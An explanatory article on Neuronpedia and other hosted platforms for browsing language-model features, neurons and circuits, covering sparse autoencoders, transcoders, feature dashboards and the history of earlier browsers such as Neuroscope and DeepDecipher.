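# Neuronpedia and other hosted platforms for browsing features and circuits in language models

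## What do these platforms let people look at?

Hosted interpretability platforms are websites for looking inside AI language models. A visitor can look up one small part of a model, read the texts that make it respond, adjust it, and see how the model's output changes. The main public platform is Neuronpedia, which Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started in 2023. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* describes it as a public database of information from inside models and a set of free tools that need no setup and no GPU (the kind of chip that runs large models). By late November 2026, the site held more than five terabytes of data and let visitors search about 50 million "features" and similar items.

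Researchers compute features from a finished model, which does not come with them as ready-made parts. They do this because of how a model handles text.

### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still study, the list has 768 numbers and passes through 12 layers. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token.

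An activation is a number, or list of numbers, that the model computes internally while processing a piece of text. The residual stream after layer 6 at the word "bridge" is an activation, and so is the output of one unit inside that layer. Activations change with the text, unlike the model's parameters, which are numbers set during training. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters for anyone to download and run. Examples include Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Neuronpedia's catalogue consists of open-weight models because a host has to run a model to record its activations.

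Each layer has two main parts, attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's. The MLP then works on each token separately, and the units inside it are the neurons. A neuron has one activation per token, and it adds a fixed vector, multiplied by that activation, to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

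### Why neurons are hard to read

Early researchers studied neurons one by one and found that some respond to several things with no evident connection. These neurons are called polysemantic. The most famous example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neuroscientists have found polysemantic neurons in brains too (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

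The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing each concept as a direction, meaning a particular pattern across many numbers. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study by the AI company Anthropic, explains geometrically why this could work. A space with many dimensions has room for far more *nearly* perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, and such directions interfere with each other only a little. Each neuron would then take part in representing many concepts, so the texts that activate it most strongly would seem unrelated.

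In autumn 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, reported that in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation, counted separately) had one main function. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined neurons' outputs, whereas most earlier work had examined what activates them. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the Bible, where the relevant John is the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes the word "John" in both. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once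 about 1% of the time or less.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also tested how many neurons matter at once. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% allowance to 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons per token, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. A complete account of one token in a big model would therefore be enormous even if every neuron were readable. Cammarata's 90% also depends on what counts as a single job, which the essay concedes. The dispute is unsettled, and Neuronpedia now hosts 8.6 million neurons from 10 models alongside its features.

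### Sparse autoencoders

Features come from a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a small separate network that rewrites a model's activation as a sum of a few pieces from a large dictionary. An SAE usually covers one place in the model, such as the residual stream after layer 9, so a model with 12 layers may have 12 SAEs or more. It works in two steps, encoding and decoding:

$$z = f(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc})$$

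$$\hat{h} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The symbols are:

- $h$, the model's activation at one token, a list of $n$ numbers;
- $W_{enc}$, the encoder matrix, with one row for each of $m$ features, where $m$ is usually much larger than $n$. Each row is a pattern to compare with $h$;
- $b_{enc}$, a list of $m$ offsets, which set how good a match has to be before a feature counts as active;
- $f$, a function that removes weak matches. The simplest choice, ReLU, turns every negative number into 0 and leaves the rest alone;
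- $z$, the resulting $m$ feature activations, nearly all of them 0;
- $W_{dec}$, the decoder matrix, whose columns are the features' directions;
- $b_{dec}$, a constant baseline;
- $\hat{h}$, the reconstruction of $h$.

A feature (some papers say "latent") is one of those $m$ directions, and researchers hope it stands for a single concept. They don't specify the concepts in advance. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to reduce both the squared error $\|h-\hat{h}\|^2$, which favours accuracy, and a penalty on the total of the feature activations in $z$, which favours using few features at a time.

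As a toy example of the arithmetic, suppose a model's activation has only two numbers and its texts involve three concepts. An SAE has learned a direction for each: (1, 0) for bridges, (0, 1) for French and (−1, −1) for chemistry. Its encoder rows, in the same order, are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.5, −0.5). The function $f$ is ReLU, and all the offsets are zero.

| Concepts in the text | $h$ | $W_{enc}h$ | $z$ | $\hat{h}$ |
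|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges 3, French 2 | (3, 2) | (3, 2, −2.5) | (3, 2, 0) | (3, 2) |
| Chemistry 4 | (−4, −4) | (−4, −4, 4) | (0, 0, 4) | (−4, −4) |
| Bridges 3, chemistry 1 | (2, −1) | (2, −1, −0.5) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) |

The first number in $h$ is polysemantic because bridges push it up and chemistry pushes it down. In the first two rows, $z$ separates the concepts perfectly, but in the third it does not. There, $h$ is three times the bridge direction plus the chemistry direction, which gives (2, −1). The chemistry match is slightly negative, so ReLU sets it to zero, and the SAE recovers bridges at strength 2 and no chemistry. The reconstruction is off by (0, −1).

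### How far to trust a feature

Real SAEs leave errors too. Templeton and colleagues trained three on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, so the result is short enough to read. The reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning that none of them activated during a sample of 10 million tokens.

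The part of an activation that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to capture matters when someone changes features. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* writes the activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error term, $h = \hat{h} + \epsilon$. Goodfire's software changed the features, left $\epsilon$ as it was, and passed the new sum to the later layers. Users therefore could not edit anything the SAE had missed.

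A more basic doubt is whether features are the model's own units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones trained on the same layer. Some insertions improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller SAEs had missed information. Larger SAEs, however, can merge simpler features into combined ones. For example, any combination of three colours and three shapes can be described with six features, two active at a time, or with nine combined features such as "blue square", one active at a time. The training penalty favours the combined features because fewer are active at once. Leask and colleagues found real cases by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, which broke a feature for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They advise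 choosing a dictionary size that suits the task, since no size they tried gave a definitive list of features.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared hundreds of SAEs and found that the features accounting for the largest share of activation tend to be less interpretable than the rest and more likely to duplicate one another. A browser full of tidy, specific features can therefore make an SAE seem more interpretable than it is. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAEs and several other methods can produce plausible-looking explanations even of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. So the fact that a feature makes sense to a human reader is, on its own, weak evidence that the model uses that concept.

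A transcoder uses equations of the same form as an SAE's, but it is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input rather than to reconstruct the activation it receives. Like an SAE, it does this through a few active features. It therefore stands in for a step of the computation, whereas an SAE describes the state at one point. This makes transcoders useful for tracing influence from one layer to the next, though their predictions, like SAE reconstructions, are inexact.

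### What "hosted" means

Someone who wants to study features without a platform has to download an open-weight model and an SAE trained for it, find a GPU with enough memory for both, and write code that captures the right activation at the right layer. To learn what a feature responds to, they then have to run a large body of text through the model and keep the passages where the feature activates most strongly.

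On a hosted platform, someone else has already run the model and stored the results. For example, the Neuronpedia page for one feature in the small model Pythia-70M-Deduped lists a run of 32,768 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 4.2 million tokens, from a public text collection. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) has 32,768 features, and the site can show the stored results for any of them without running the model again.

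The host also keeps models running, because stored results cannot cover a sentence that a visitor has just written. According to Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use*, the site saves the results of searches and steering runs so that shared links load at once. Recomputing them would add about 10 seconds, or much longer when the GPUs are busy. Quick tests of one feature run live each time. In August 2026, Lin publicly released the program that runs the site's models (*Introducing: interp-engine*, 2026).

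The host chooses the models, SAEs and texts, so a researcher who needs a different layer or a specialised dataset has to download the weights instead. Platforms can also shut down. Goodfire, for example, released a browser interface for Llama-3-8B in September 2024 and had withdrawn it by February 2026.

### A visit, start to finish

A visitor who wants to know how Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, represents cats can search for "cats" in the feature labels, which are short, mostly machine-written descriptions of what each feature responds to. They can also enter a sentence, and the site will run it through a model and list the features that activated most strongly. Neuronpedia's documentation demonstrates this on GPT-2 Small with a sentence about Dickens's *Great Expectations*. When the user narrows the search to the two words of the title, the top result becomes a feature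 that is active on "Great" and has little to do with Dickens.

Clicking a result opens the feature's dashboard, which shows its label, its statistics and its top-activating examples (the stored passages on which it activates most strongly). Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* describes a box on the page for testing any text live. If the top examples all mention cats, a visitor can enter a sentence about lions, or about a "cat scan", and see which tokens activate the feature.

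Visitors can also steer the model, which means changing its activations while it runs, usually by adding a feature's direction to the residual stream, and then comparing the new output with the ordinary one. If the steered model answers an unrelated question by talking about cats, the direction has some influence on what the model writes, which the examples alone could not establish.

The last tool starts from a prediction instead of a feature. The visitor types a prompt, and a few seconds later the site draws an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others and to the predicted next token. On Gemma-2-2B, these features come from transcoders. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced the public release of the method and a viewer on Neuronpedia, says these graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps behind an output. Each feature in the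 graph links to its description on the site, so visitors can find features they would not have thought to search for.

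## Which platforms have existed, and which are still running?

By late 2026, Neuronpedia was the only large public browser of language-model internals that was clearly still growing. It was not the first such browser, and Lin built it on data from two earlier projects. Several others have appeared since, most of which cover a single model.

### Browsers before Neuronpedia

In April 2020 OpenAI released Microscope, a website for looking inside image models. It had pictures for every significant layer and neuron of eight or nine vision models (the announcement, OpenAI's *Microscope*, gives both numbers). Many of the pictures were feature visualizations, synthetic images that a program adjusts until they activate a neuron as strongly as possible.

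OpenAI explained the purpose with an example. A researcher might propose that one neuron in the vision model Inception V1 detects cars by combining a neuron for wheels with a neuron for windows. If the researcher links to all three neurons, readers can look at them within seconds and judge the claim for themselves. The links also show which of the five versions of Inception V1 the researcher meant. Sharing the pictures saved other researchers from work that could take hundreds of GPU hours. The Next Web's *Is this what machines see when they dream?* (2020) quotes OpenAI's description of the main benefit as "persistent, shared artifacts" for comparing models over a long period.

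Feature visualization works poorly for language models because a token, unlike the colour of a pixel, can't be changed slightly. Browsers for language models therefore show real passages of text. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, took this approach in Neuroscope, which he launched in 2022. Each neuron has its own page with the 20 passages, each 1,024 tokens long, that activate it most strongly. For example, one neuron in a tiny one-layer model is active on "the" after "love", in what seem to be comments on arts and crafts blogs.

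According to *DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023), Neuroscope covers 25 models, including four versions of GPT-2 and three Pythia models. Nanda found the examples by running the models over large amounts of text, including 9 billion tokens for each model that used the OpenWebText collection. The site had no written labels, so visitors had to work out what the examples had in common.

OpenAI added labels in May 2023, when it released a viewer with descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. GPT-4 wrote and scored the descriptions. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* acknowledges that most of them scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had a description that scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that the description accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activity. In 2024 OpenAI included a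 neuron viewer in Transformer Debugger, a set of tools mainly for GPT-2 Small.

Later in 2023, Garde and colleagues, working with the AI safety group Apart Research, combined both projects in a third browser, DeepDecipher. It had Neuroscope's examples for all 25 models and OpenAI's labels for two. Users could also search one model's neurons by word. A search for "apple" found eight neurons that respond to the word, of which five were about the company, two were about the fruit, and one was ambiguous. Programs could fetch the same data through an API.

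These sites aged as new models came out. Neuroscope is not kept up to date with newer models, Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, report. Adding models would not be enough to fix it, because many newer models have a different kind of neuron. In GPT-2, a neuron takes one weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and converts it into an activation. In Llama and in OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, a neuron takes two weighted sums, $g$ and $u$, and combines them into an activation $a$:

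$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(g)\times u, \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(g)=\frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}$$

Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative numbers into small negative ones, never below about −0.28. Since $g$ and $u$ can each be positive or negative, a neuron has four possible sign combinations and may do something different in each.

Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose positive activations promote the word "again". When $g$ and $u$ are both negative, which happens about 17% of the time, the neuron is most active where "again" is a plausible next word, such as after "once". When both are positive, its strongest activations have no obvious pattern. Two positive numbers can produce a much larger activation than two negative ones, because Swish shrinks a negative $g$. A list of the top examples, like Neuroscope's, would therefore show only the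 passages without a pattern, and a visitor would probably conclude that the neuron could not be interpreted. Gerstner and Schütze's browser, GLUScope, sorts examples by sign, but it has pages for only a few neurons in one model.

### The explanation game

Lin began Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference site for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) describes how he used OpenAI's data and code together with examples from Neuroscope. William Saunders, one of the OpenAI researchers behind the GPT-4 labels, advised Lin informally. The site became a game within about three weeks.

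Players saw one neuron at a time, with the passages that activated it most strongly as clues. They could vote for an existing explanation or write their own. The site scored new explanations by OpenAI's method, in which a language model predicts the neuron's activations from the explanation alone. Each score cost about 24 cents, which Lin paid himself, so he limited players to three new explanations a day and later to ten. The first round covered one layer of GPT-2 Small. Lin later turned the game into a role-playing adventure with pixel art, leaderboards and a shop. In a second mode, players checked other people's explanations and earned "bones" to spend on hats for their characters and pets.

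Players wrote more than 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. The comparison favored players, because they could vote for an existing explanation if they liked it, and so had most reason to write their own where GPT-4 had done badly. The score was also unreliable. Lin noticed that it often failed to account for context: if a neuron's top examples were "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat", the explanation "the word 'cat'" would often score higher than the more accurate "cat with a color before it". Players noticed this too, and one comment that survives on Neuronpedia reads "GPT's incorrect answer, which scores more points". The result is good evidence that amateurs could compete with GPT-4 on OpenAI's test, but much weaker evidence about whose explanations were right.

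When Lin released the first version, he published a list of ways the project could fail:

- too few people might care about AI safety;
- neurons might be the wrong unit to study, and the site might be unable to switch to a better one;
- even the best human explanations might be poor;
- the scoring method might be bad and impossible to improve;
- the game might not be engaging enough;
- bugs, spam or a lack of money might sink it;
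- AI companies might shut it down with legal threats;
- it might be too slow to help prevent harm from AI.

Several researchers raised the worry about neurons, which turned out to be the important one, as soon as they tried the game. Nanda suggested adding a button to report that a neuron was a "polysemantic mess". Others offered Lin directions they had found with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). By the end of the trial period, the game included about 3,000 working features from Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Riggs and Aidan Ewart, who were among the first to train SAEs on language models.

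Scale was also a problem. Players wrote far fewer explanations than there are neurons in GPT-2 Small (36,864), which was already a very small model by 2023.

### The turn to features

In early 2024 Lin closed the game and rebuilt Neuronpedia as a tool for researchers. He later wrote that the game had served only one part of one research question. Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher who had trained SAEs on every residual-stream layer of GPT-2 Small, set the new direction.

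Researchers wanted a host because SAEs such as Bloom's have so many features, each of which needs its own dashboard. Bloom's contain about 300,000, roughly eight times as many as the model has neurons. Neuronpedia stored the dashboards and ran the SAEs live. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the first labels, which Lin and Bloom admitted were not very good. They also said that they didn't know which tools researchers would need and that they expected to drop some of what they built.

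Neuronpedia opened an API in March 2024. DeepDecipher had offered an interpretability API the year before, although Neuronpedia still describes its own as the world's first. Lin has also called it the first "interpretability and steering API", which is easier to defend because Neuronpedia's API later added steering, whereas DeepDecipher's served stored data about neurons.

On March 31, 2025, after two months spent mostly on preparing the code, Lin released Neuronpedia as open-source software. Anyone could now run a copy, in public or in private, and load their own model and features into it. He also made the site's data available for download. At that point it comprised:

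- 11 models;
- more than 60 million features and similar items;
- more than 50 million explanations;
- more than 3 billion stored activations, in a collection of over 4 terabytes.

The release made the collection less dependent on one website. If Neuronpedia closed, someone else could put the stored pages back online, although they would still have to pay for GPUs to restore the live tools.

### Partners and holdings since 2025

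Neuronpedia had already worked with academic groups and outside researchers. From mid-2025 it also became a place where AI companies published interactive versions of their own interpretability research. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, the site's blog, records the main additions:

- **June 2025:** Circuit Tracer, which draws attribution graphs. It was the first collaboration with Anthropic.
- **January 2026:** Assistant Axis, a tool from the Anthropic Fellows research programme for watching a model drift away from its usual assistant character, and Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's SAEs and transcoders for its Gemma 3 models.
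- **April 2026:** attribution graphs that include attention heads, from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, and a viewer for a small experimental model from OpenAI.
- **May to July 2026:** three Anthropic tools. Natural Language Autoencoders translate activations into plain English, HeadVis displays attention heads, and the Jacobian Lens shows which concepts a model "holds in mind" at each token.
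- **October 2026:** Drift Calibrator, an interface experiment with the MIT Media Lab.

Hosting a new model can take more than uploading files. OpenAI's experimental model had learned only from Python code, and Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) report in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that the site's usual labelling method produced useless descriptions such as "snippets of code". The team wrote a new labeller for Python, which gave more specific results such as "for loop and its iterable". Ordinary Python files also caused problems because their comments and names contain words the model had never seen, so the team simplified a public collection of code and made the pages from that. Lin and colleagues still warned researchers to be careful with the release because nobody had fully validated it.

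The team has also taken on more of the software behind the site. In January 2026, Neuronpedia said that it and SAELens, a widely used library for training SAEs, were the same organization.

By late November 2026 the site listed 43 models, almost four times as many as in March 2025. Google made 21 of them and Alibaba 12, so the catalogue depends heavily on those two companies' decisions to publish their models. The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.3 70B and include recent releases such as Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The data had grown from over four terabytes to over five. The feature count was 60 million in 2025 and is now 50 million, but the current figure counts features that visitors can search, so the collection hasn't necessarily shrunk.

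Much of the growth since 2025 has been in other kinds of data. According to Neuronpedia, HeadVis covers more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. In February 2026, Gerstner and Schütze could fairly say that Neuronpedia was not really designed for exploring neurons, although the site had started with them. In November, the site added 8.6 million neurons and 1.3 million explanations from community researchers, which gave it far more neurons than any earlier browser described here. The neuron coverage is still uneven and leaves out most of the site's models.

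### Other browsers

Anthropic publishes feature pages alongside some of its own studies, including the 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet. These pages are static, so visitors can read stored examples but cannot test a new sentence or steer the model. Anthropic keeps Claude's parameters private, so an outside host cannot add those functions. Callum McDougall, an interpretability researcher, recreated the pages' design as open-source software, and Neuronpedia used his version for its first SAE dashboards.

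In October 2024 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that worked with neurons instead of features, released machine-written descriptions of all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with separate descriptions for positive and negative activations. These descriptions were the labels in Monitor, a website where users could see which neurons contributed to a model's answer and adjust groups of them. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) put the cost at about 4.6 cents per neuron, or roughly $21,000 for the model. Lin had paid 24 cents in 2023 just to score one explanation. On Choi and colleagues' automated test, the machine-written descriptions averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's. The test has weaknesses like those of the game's score, but by then there was little practical reason to ask players to label neurons one by one.

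Goodfire's browser, released on September 25, 2024, was closer to a consumer product. It let people chat with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, see which features had influenced a reply, and turn those features up or down. The features came from an SAE that Goodfire had trained on a large set of real chatbot conversations. Goodfire thought people would understand the technology best by using it, and planned a toolkit for software developers next.

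In February 2026 Goodfire added a notice to the original announcement saying that the demo and the API "have been deprecated", without giving a reason. Losing the API probably mattered more to outside users than losing the demo, because any program that relied on the API would need another source of features. Neuronpedia still hosts Goodfire's SAE for a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, but that SAE has different features from the ones people explored in the demo.

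Weightpedia is a newer and much smaller project by Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim. It catalogues individual weights, the parameters that connect a model's units. Ordinary models have too many connections for this to be practical, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim use OpenAI's experimental Python model, in which most weights are zero. They pick a nonzero weight at random, set it to zero, and measure how much the model's predicted probabilities change across many samples of code. They then examine samples with large changes and samples with small ones. They aim to write a short program that correctly predicts when the weight matters, which is a much stricter test than finding a plausible label. As of April 2026, they had posted their first visualizations and case studies.

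The table lists the latest information on each browser. "Unclear" means there is no good recent evidence about whether the public site still works.

| Browser | Released | Main contents | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Microscope | 2020 | Neurons in eight or nine image models | Unclear |
| Neuroscope | 2022 | Top examples for neurons in 25 language models | No newer models added, as of February 2026 |
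| OpenAI's neuron viewer | 2023 | GPT-4 labels for the neurons of GPT-2 XL | Site unclear; OpenAI released the data and code |
| DeepDecipher | 2023 | Neuroscope's examples, with OpenAI's labels for two models | Unclear |
| Neuronpedia | 2023 | Features, neurons, attention heads and live tools for 43 models | Active in November 2026 |
| Anthropic's feature pages | 2023 onwards | Stored examples for features in Anthropic's own models | Unclear; static pages, with no live model to maintain |
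| Goodfire's demo and API | 2024 | Chat and steering with features, starting with Llama-3-8B | Deprecated by February 2026 |
| Transluce's Monitor | 2024 | Labelled neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Unclear |
| GLUScope | 2026 | A few neurons in OLMo-7B, sorted by sign | Online in February 2026 |
| Weightpedia | 2026 | Single weights in OpenAI's Python model | Early stage in April 2026 |

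## What does a feature dashboard show, and how is it made?

A feature dashboard shows the text that activates a feature and the words the feature makes the model more or less likely to write. A program generates most of the page before anyone visits it. Neuronpedia uses *SAEDashboard* (Decode Research, 2024), which takes a model, an SAE, the point in the model where the SAE reads activations, and a set of texts. It runs the texts through the model, then passes the activations through the SAE's encoder to compute how active each feature is on each token. For an SAE with 16,384 features and 4.7 million tokens of text, that is about 77 billion numbers, nearly all zero. The program therefore processes small groups of features (64 at a time in one of its examples) and keeps statistics and a selection of passages for each feature.

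### One feature, panel by panel

Gemma-2-2B has a feature that Neuronpedia labels "terms related to the word 'head' and its various forms and combinations", a label written by a language model. The feature belongs to an SAE that Google DeepMind trained on the residual stream after layer 5. According to Neuronpedia's listed settings, the dashboards for this SAE use 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens, from a version of the Pile (a large public text collection) without the copyrighted material.

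The top-activating examples take up most of a typical page. To choose them, the program scores each passage $x$ by the feature's highest activation on any token $t$ in it:

$$s_i(x)=\max_t z_i(x,t)$$

A feature dashboard shows the passages where the feature activates most strongly. It shades each token by the feature's activation, so readers can see which words the feature is active on. In an illustration from Google DeepMind (2024), a feature for idioms is active on "hot" in "hot cakes", "Croesus" in "rich like Croesus" and "nail" in "hit the nail on the head".

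Activation density is the percentage of tokens on which the feature is active. For the "head" feature it is 0.042%, or about one token in 2,400. That is roughly 2,000 tokens in a sample of 4.7 million, too many to read individually, so the activation histogram shows how many fall at each strength. This SAE uses the JumpReLU function, which sets any value below a learned threshold to zero, so the histogram starts at that threshold.

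The next panel concerns the model's output. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The dashboard estimates how much the feature raises or lowers the logit of each token $v$:

$$\ell_i(v)=d_i\cdot u_v$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's direction (column $i$ of the decoder matrix $W_{dec}$), and $u_v$ is the column for token $v$ in the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which the model uses to score tokens. The calculation for the whole vocabulary is $W_U^{\top}d_i$, which uses only the parameters of the model and the SAE, and no text.

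The page lists the ten highest and ten lowest results. For the "head" feature, the highest are " head" (2.56), " HEAD" (2.48) and " Head" (2.46), and the other seven are also forms of the word. So many forms appear because the model has separate tokens for a word with a capital letter, a plural ending or a space in front. The lowest, which start at −0.90, include "Allo", "miracle" and "Lester" and have no obvious theme. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, a 2024 study of GPT-2 Small, found that it is rare for both lists to make sense. The order of the tokens is more informative than the exact numbers, because the feature's activation multiplies the numbers and the model rescales the residual stream before scoring tokens.

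A list of similar features uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two directions align:

$$\cos(d_i,d_j)=\frac{d_i\cdot d_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d_j\|}$$

The similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the toy SAE described earlier, the bridges and French features have a similarity of 0, while the bridges and chemistry features have a similarity of −0.71. If a real feature's page shows several close neighbours, the SAE may have split one concept among several features.

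Finally, the live test box runs a visitor's own text through the model and returns the feature's activation on every token. The GPT-2 study used live tests on a feature for women's names. GPT-2 splits "Carole" into "Car" and "ole", and the feature is active on "ole" there but not on "ole" by itself. For the "head" feature, useful tests would be "forehead", "head of department" and "skull", and the label would be too narrow if "skull" activated the feature.

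### Reading the panels together

The "head" feature is unusually easy to read. The table compares it with three others from Neuronpedia.

| Label | Model and layer | Density | Among the highest logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forms of the word "head" | Gemma-2-2B, layer 5 | 0.042% | " head", " HEAD", " Head" |
| "details and labels" | Gemma-2-2B, layer 16 | 0.469% | ":", "::", ":[" |
| "numbers and separators" | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 2.132% | "and", "to", "for" |
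| "the concept of drift" | Gemma-3-27B-IT, layer 16 | 0.004% | "drifted", "は", "driftwood" |

For the feature in the second row, Neuronpedia has another label, "sections related to system specifications and job details", which describes the texts but not what the feature does in them. The ten tokens with the highest logits all contain a colon. The feature is probably active on field names in forms and lists, such as "Name" or "Rank", and promotes the colon that comes next. This interpretation depends on both the examples and the logits.

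The feature in the third row is active on about one token in 47. The tokens with its highest logits on Neuronpedia are mostly common words that could follow almost anything, so they are little help in working out what the feature does.

Ten tokens can also be a misleading sample of a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The top logits of one GPT-2 feature suggested that it promoted two-letter capitalised tokens, but a plot of the logits for the whole vocabulary showed that it promoted all kinds of tokens in capitals. Another feature had no obvious role until researchers separated tokens that begin with a space from tokens that don't.

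### Logits show only the direct effect

The logit formula skips every layer between the feature and the output. Gemma-2-2B has 20 layers after layer 5, and any of them can strengthen, cancel or redirect what the "head" feature adds.

Logits are also harder to interpret in Gemma 2 because it uses the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to score output tokens. A feature that merely recognises "head" in the input is likely to point in nearly the same direction as that word's vector in the matrix. It would then have high logits for "head" even if there were no reason for the word to appear again.

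Llama-3.1-8B has separate input and output matrices, so recognizing a token can be distinguished from predicting it. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) compared features' encoder patterns with the input matrix and their directions with the output matrix. In Llama's early layers, many features matched a coherent group of input tokens, but almost none had coherent logits. By the last layer, more than half had coherent logits. The "head" page is therefore strong evidence that the feature concerns the word, but much weaker evidence that it makes the model write the word.

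Most features don't have such tidy logits. Liu and Deng called a feature's logits coherent if the top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar representations in the model, and if the effect was concentrated on a few tokens. Only 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B passed, though this figure is rough because they set the cut-offs at the median of one layer. Coherent logits do carry causal information. When Liu and Deng switched off features with coherent logits in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the logit of each feature's top token changed more than when they switched off a feature of similar strength with incoherent logits, in 88–100% of comparisons.

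A feature without coherent logits may still matter. For example, it can change which earlier tokens an attention head in the next layer uses, without promoting any particular word. *Query Lens*, a 2026 method, accounts for effects that pass through later parts of the model and finds coherent groups of tokens for features that ordinary logits do not explain.

### Examples depend on the dataset

A dashboard can only show passages from the texts that its makers chose, which vary across the site. For a set of SAEs on the older Gemma-2B, Neuronpedia used 24,576 prompts from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. For the "drift" feature, it used 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens from two collections of chatbot conversations, about 26 times as much text as for the "head" feature. The "drift" feature is active on only 0.004% of tokens, so this sample contains nearly 5,000 active tokens, whereas one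 the size of the "head" sample, 4.7 million tokens, would contain about 190.

Comparing densities across datasets is therefore risky. "Drift" looks about ten times rarer than "head", but one number comes from conversations and the other from the Pile. A feature for legal Latin could look dead on chat logs but activate often on court records. For the same reason, a page made from ordinary web text might show misleading examples, or none, for a feature that responds to attempts to jailbreak a chatbot.

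Even a very large sample of text can miss what activates a neuron most strongly. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Using those descriptions, a model could write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, about 2,000 times the size of the sample behind the "head" page.

Showing only the passages that activate a feature most strongly introduces another bias, because weaker activations can have a broader meaning. Cammarata describes a neuron that activates most strongly on text about the Titanic, and more weakly on voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. A page of top examples would make it look specific to the Titanic.

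How much this matters depends on how much the model uses weak activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3%, which supports the usual practice of showing extremes. However, they studied neurons in only one model, and the finding may not hold for SAE features. Weak activations are also a likely source of false alarms for anyone relying on a label to detect a concept.

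### A dashboard for negative activations

In an ordinary SAE, ReLU or a similar function removes negative activations, so a dashboard needs only one list of examples. Dashboards for OpenAI's experimental Python model needed more than one, because both positive and negative activations of its units carry meaning.

Lin and colleagues therefore made a dashboard that shows the strongest positive and negative examples side by side, with a separate label for each set. One neuron's strongest positive activations are on the Python keyword `for` and its strongest negative activations are on the built-in function `sorted`, but a standard page would have shown only the positive examples.

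The top examples also became easier to interpret once the team switched to the simplified code described earlier. The resulting pages show how the model behaves on code like its training data, but they show much less about how it handles unfamiliar text.

### Dashboards for attention heads

Attention heads need a different kind of page because they connect pairs of tokens. For each token (the query), a head assigns a weight to that token and every earlier one (the keys), and brings in information from the keys in proportion to their weights. Shading single tokens would hide most of these connections. Anthropic's HeadVis instead draws lines between tokens.

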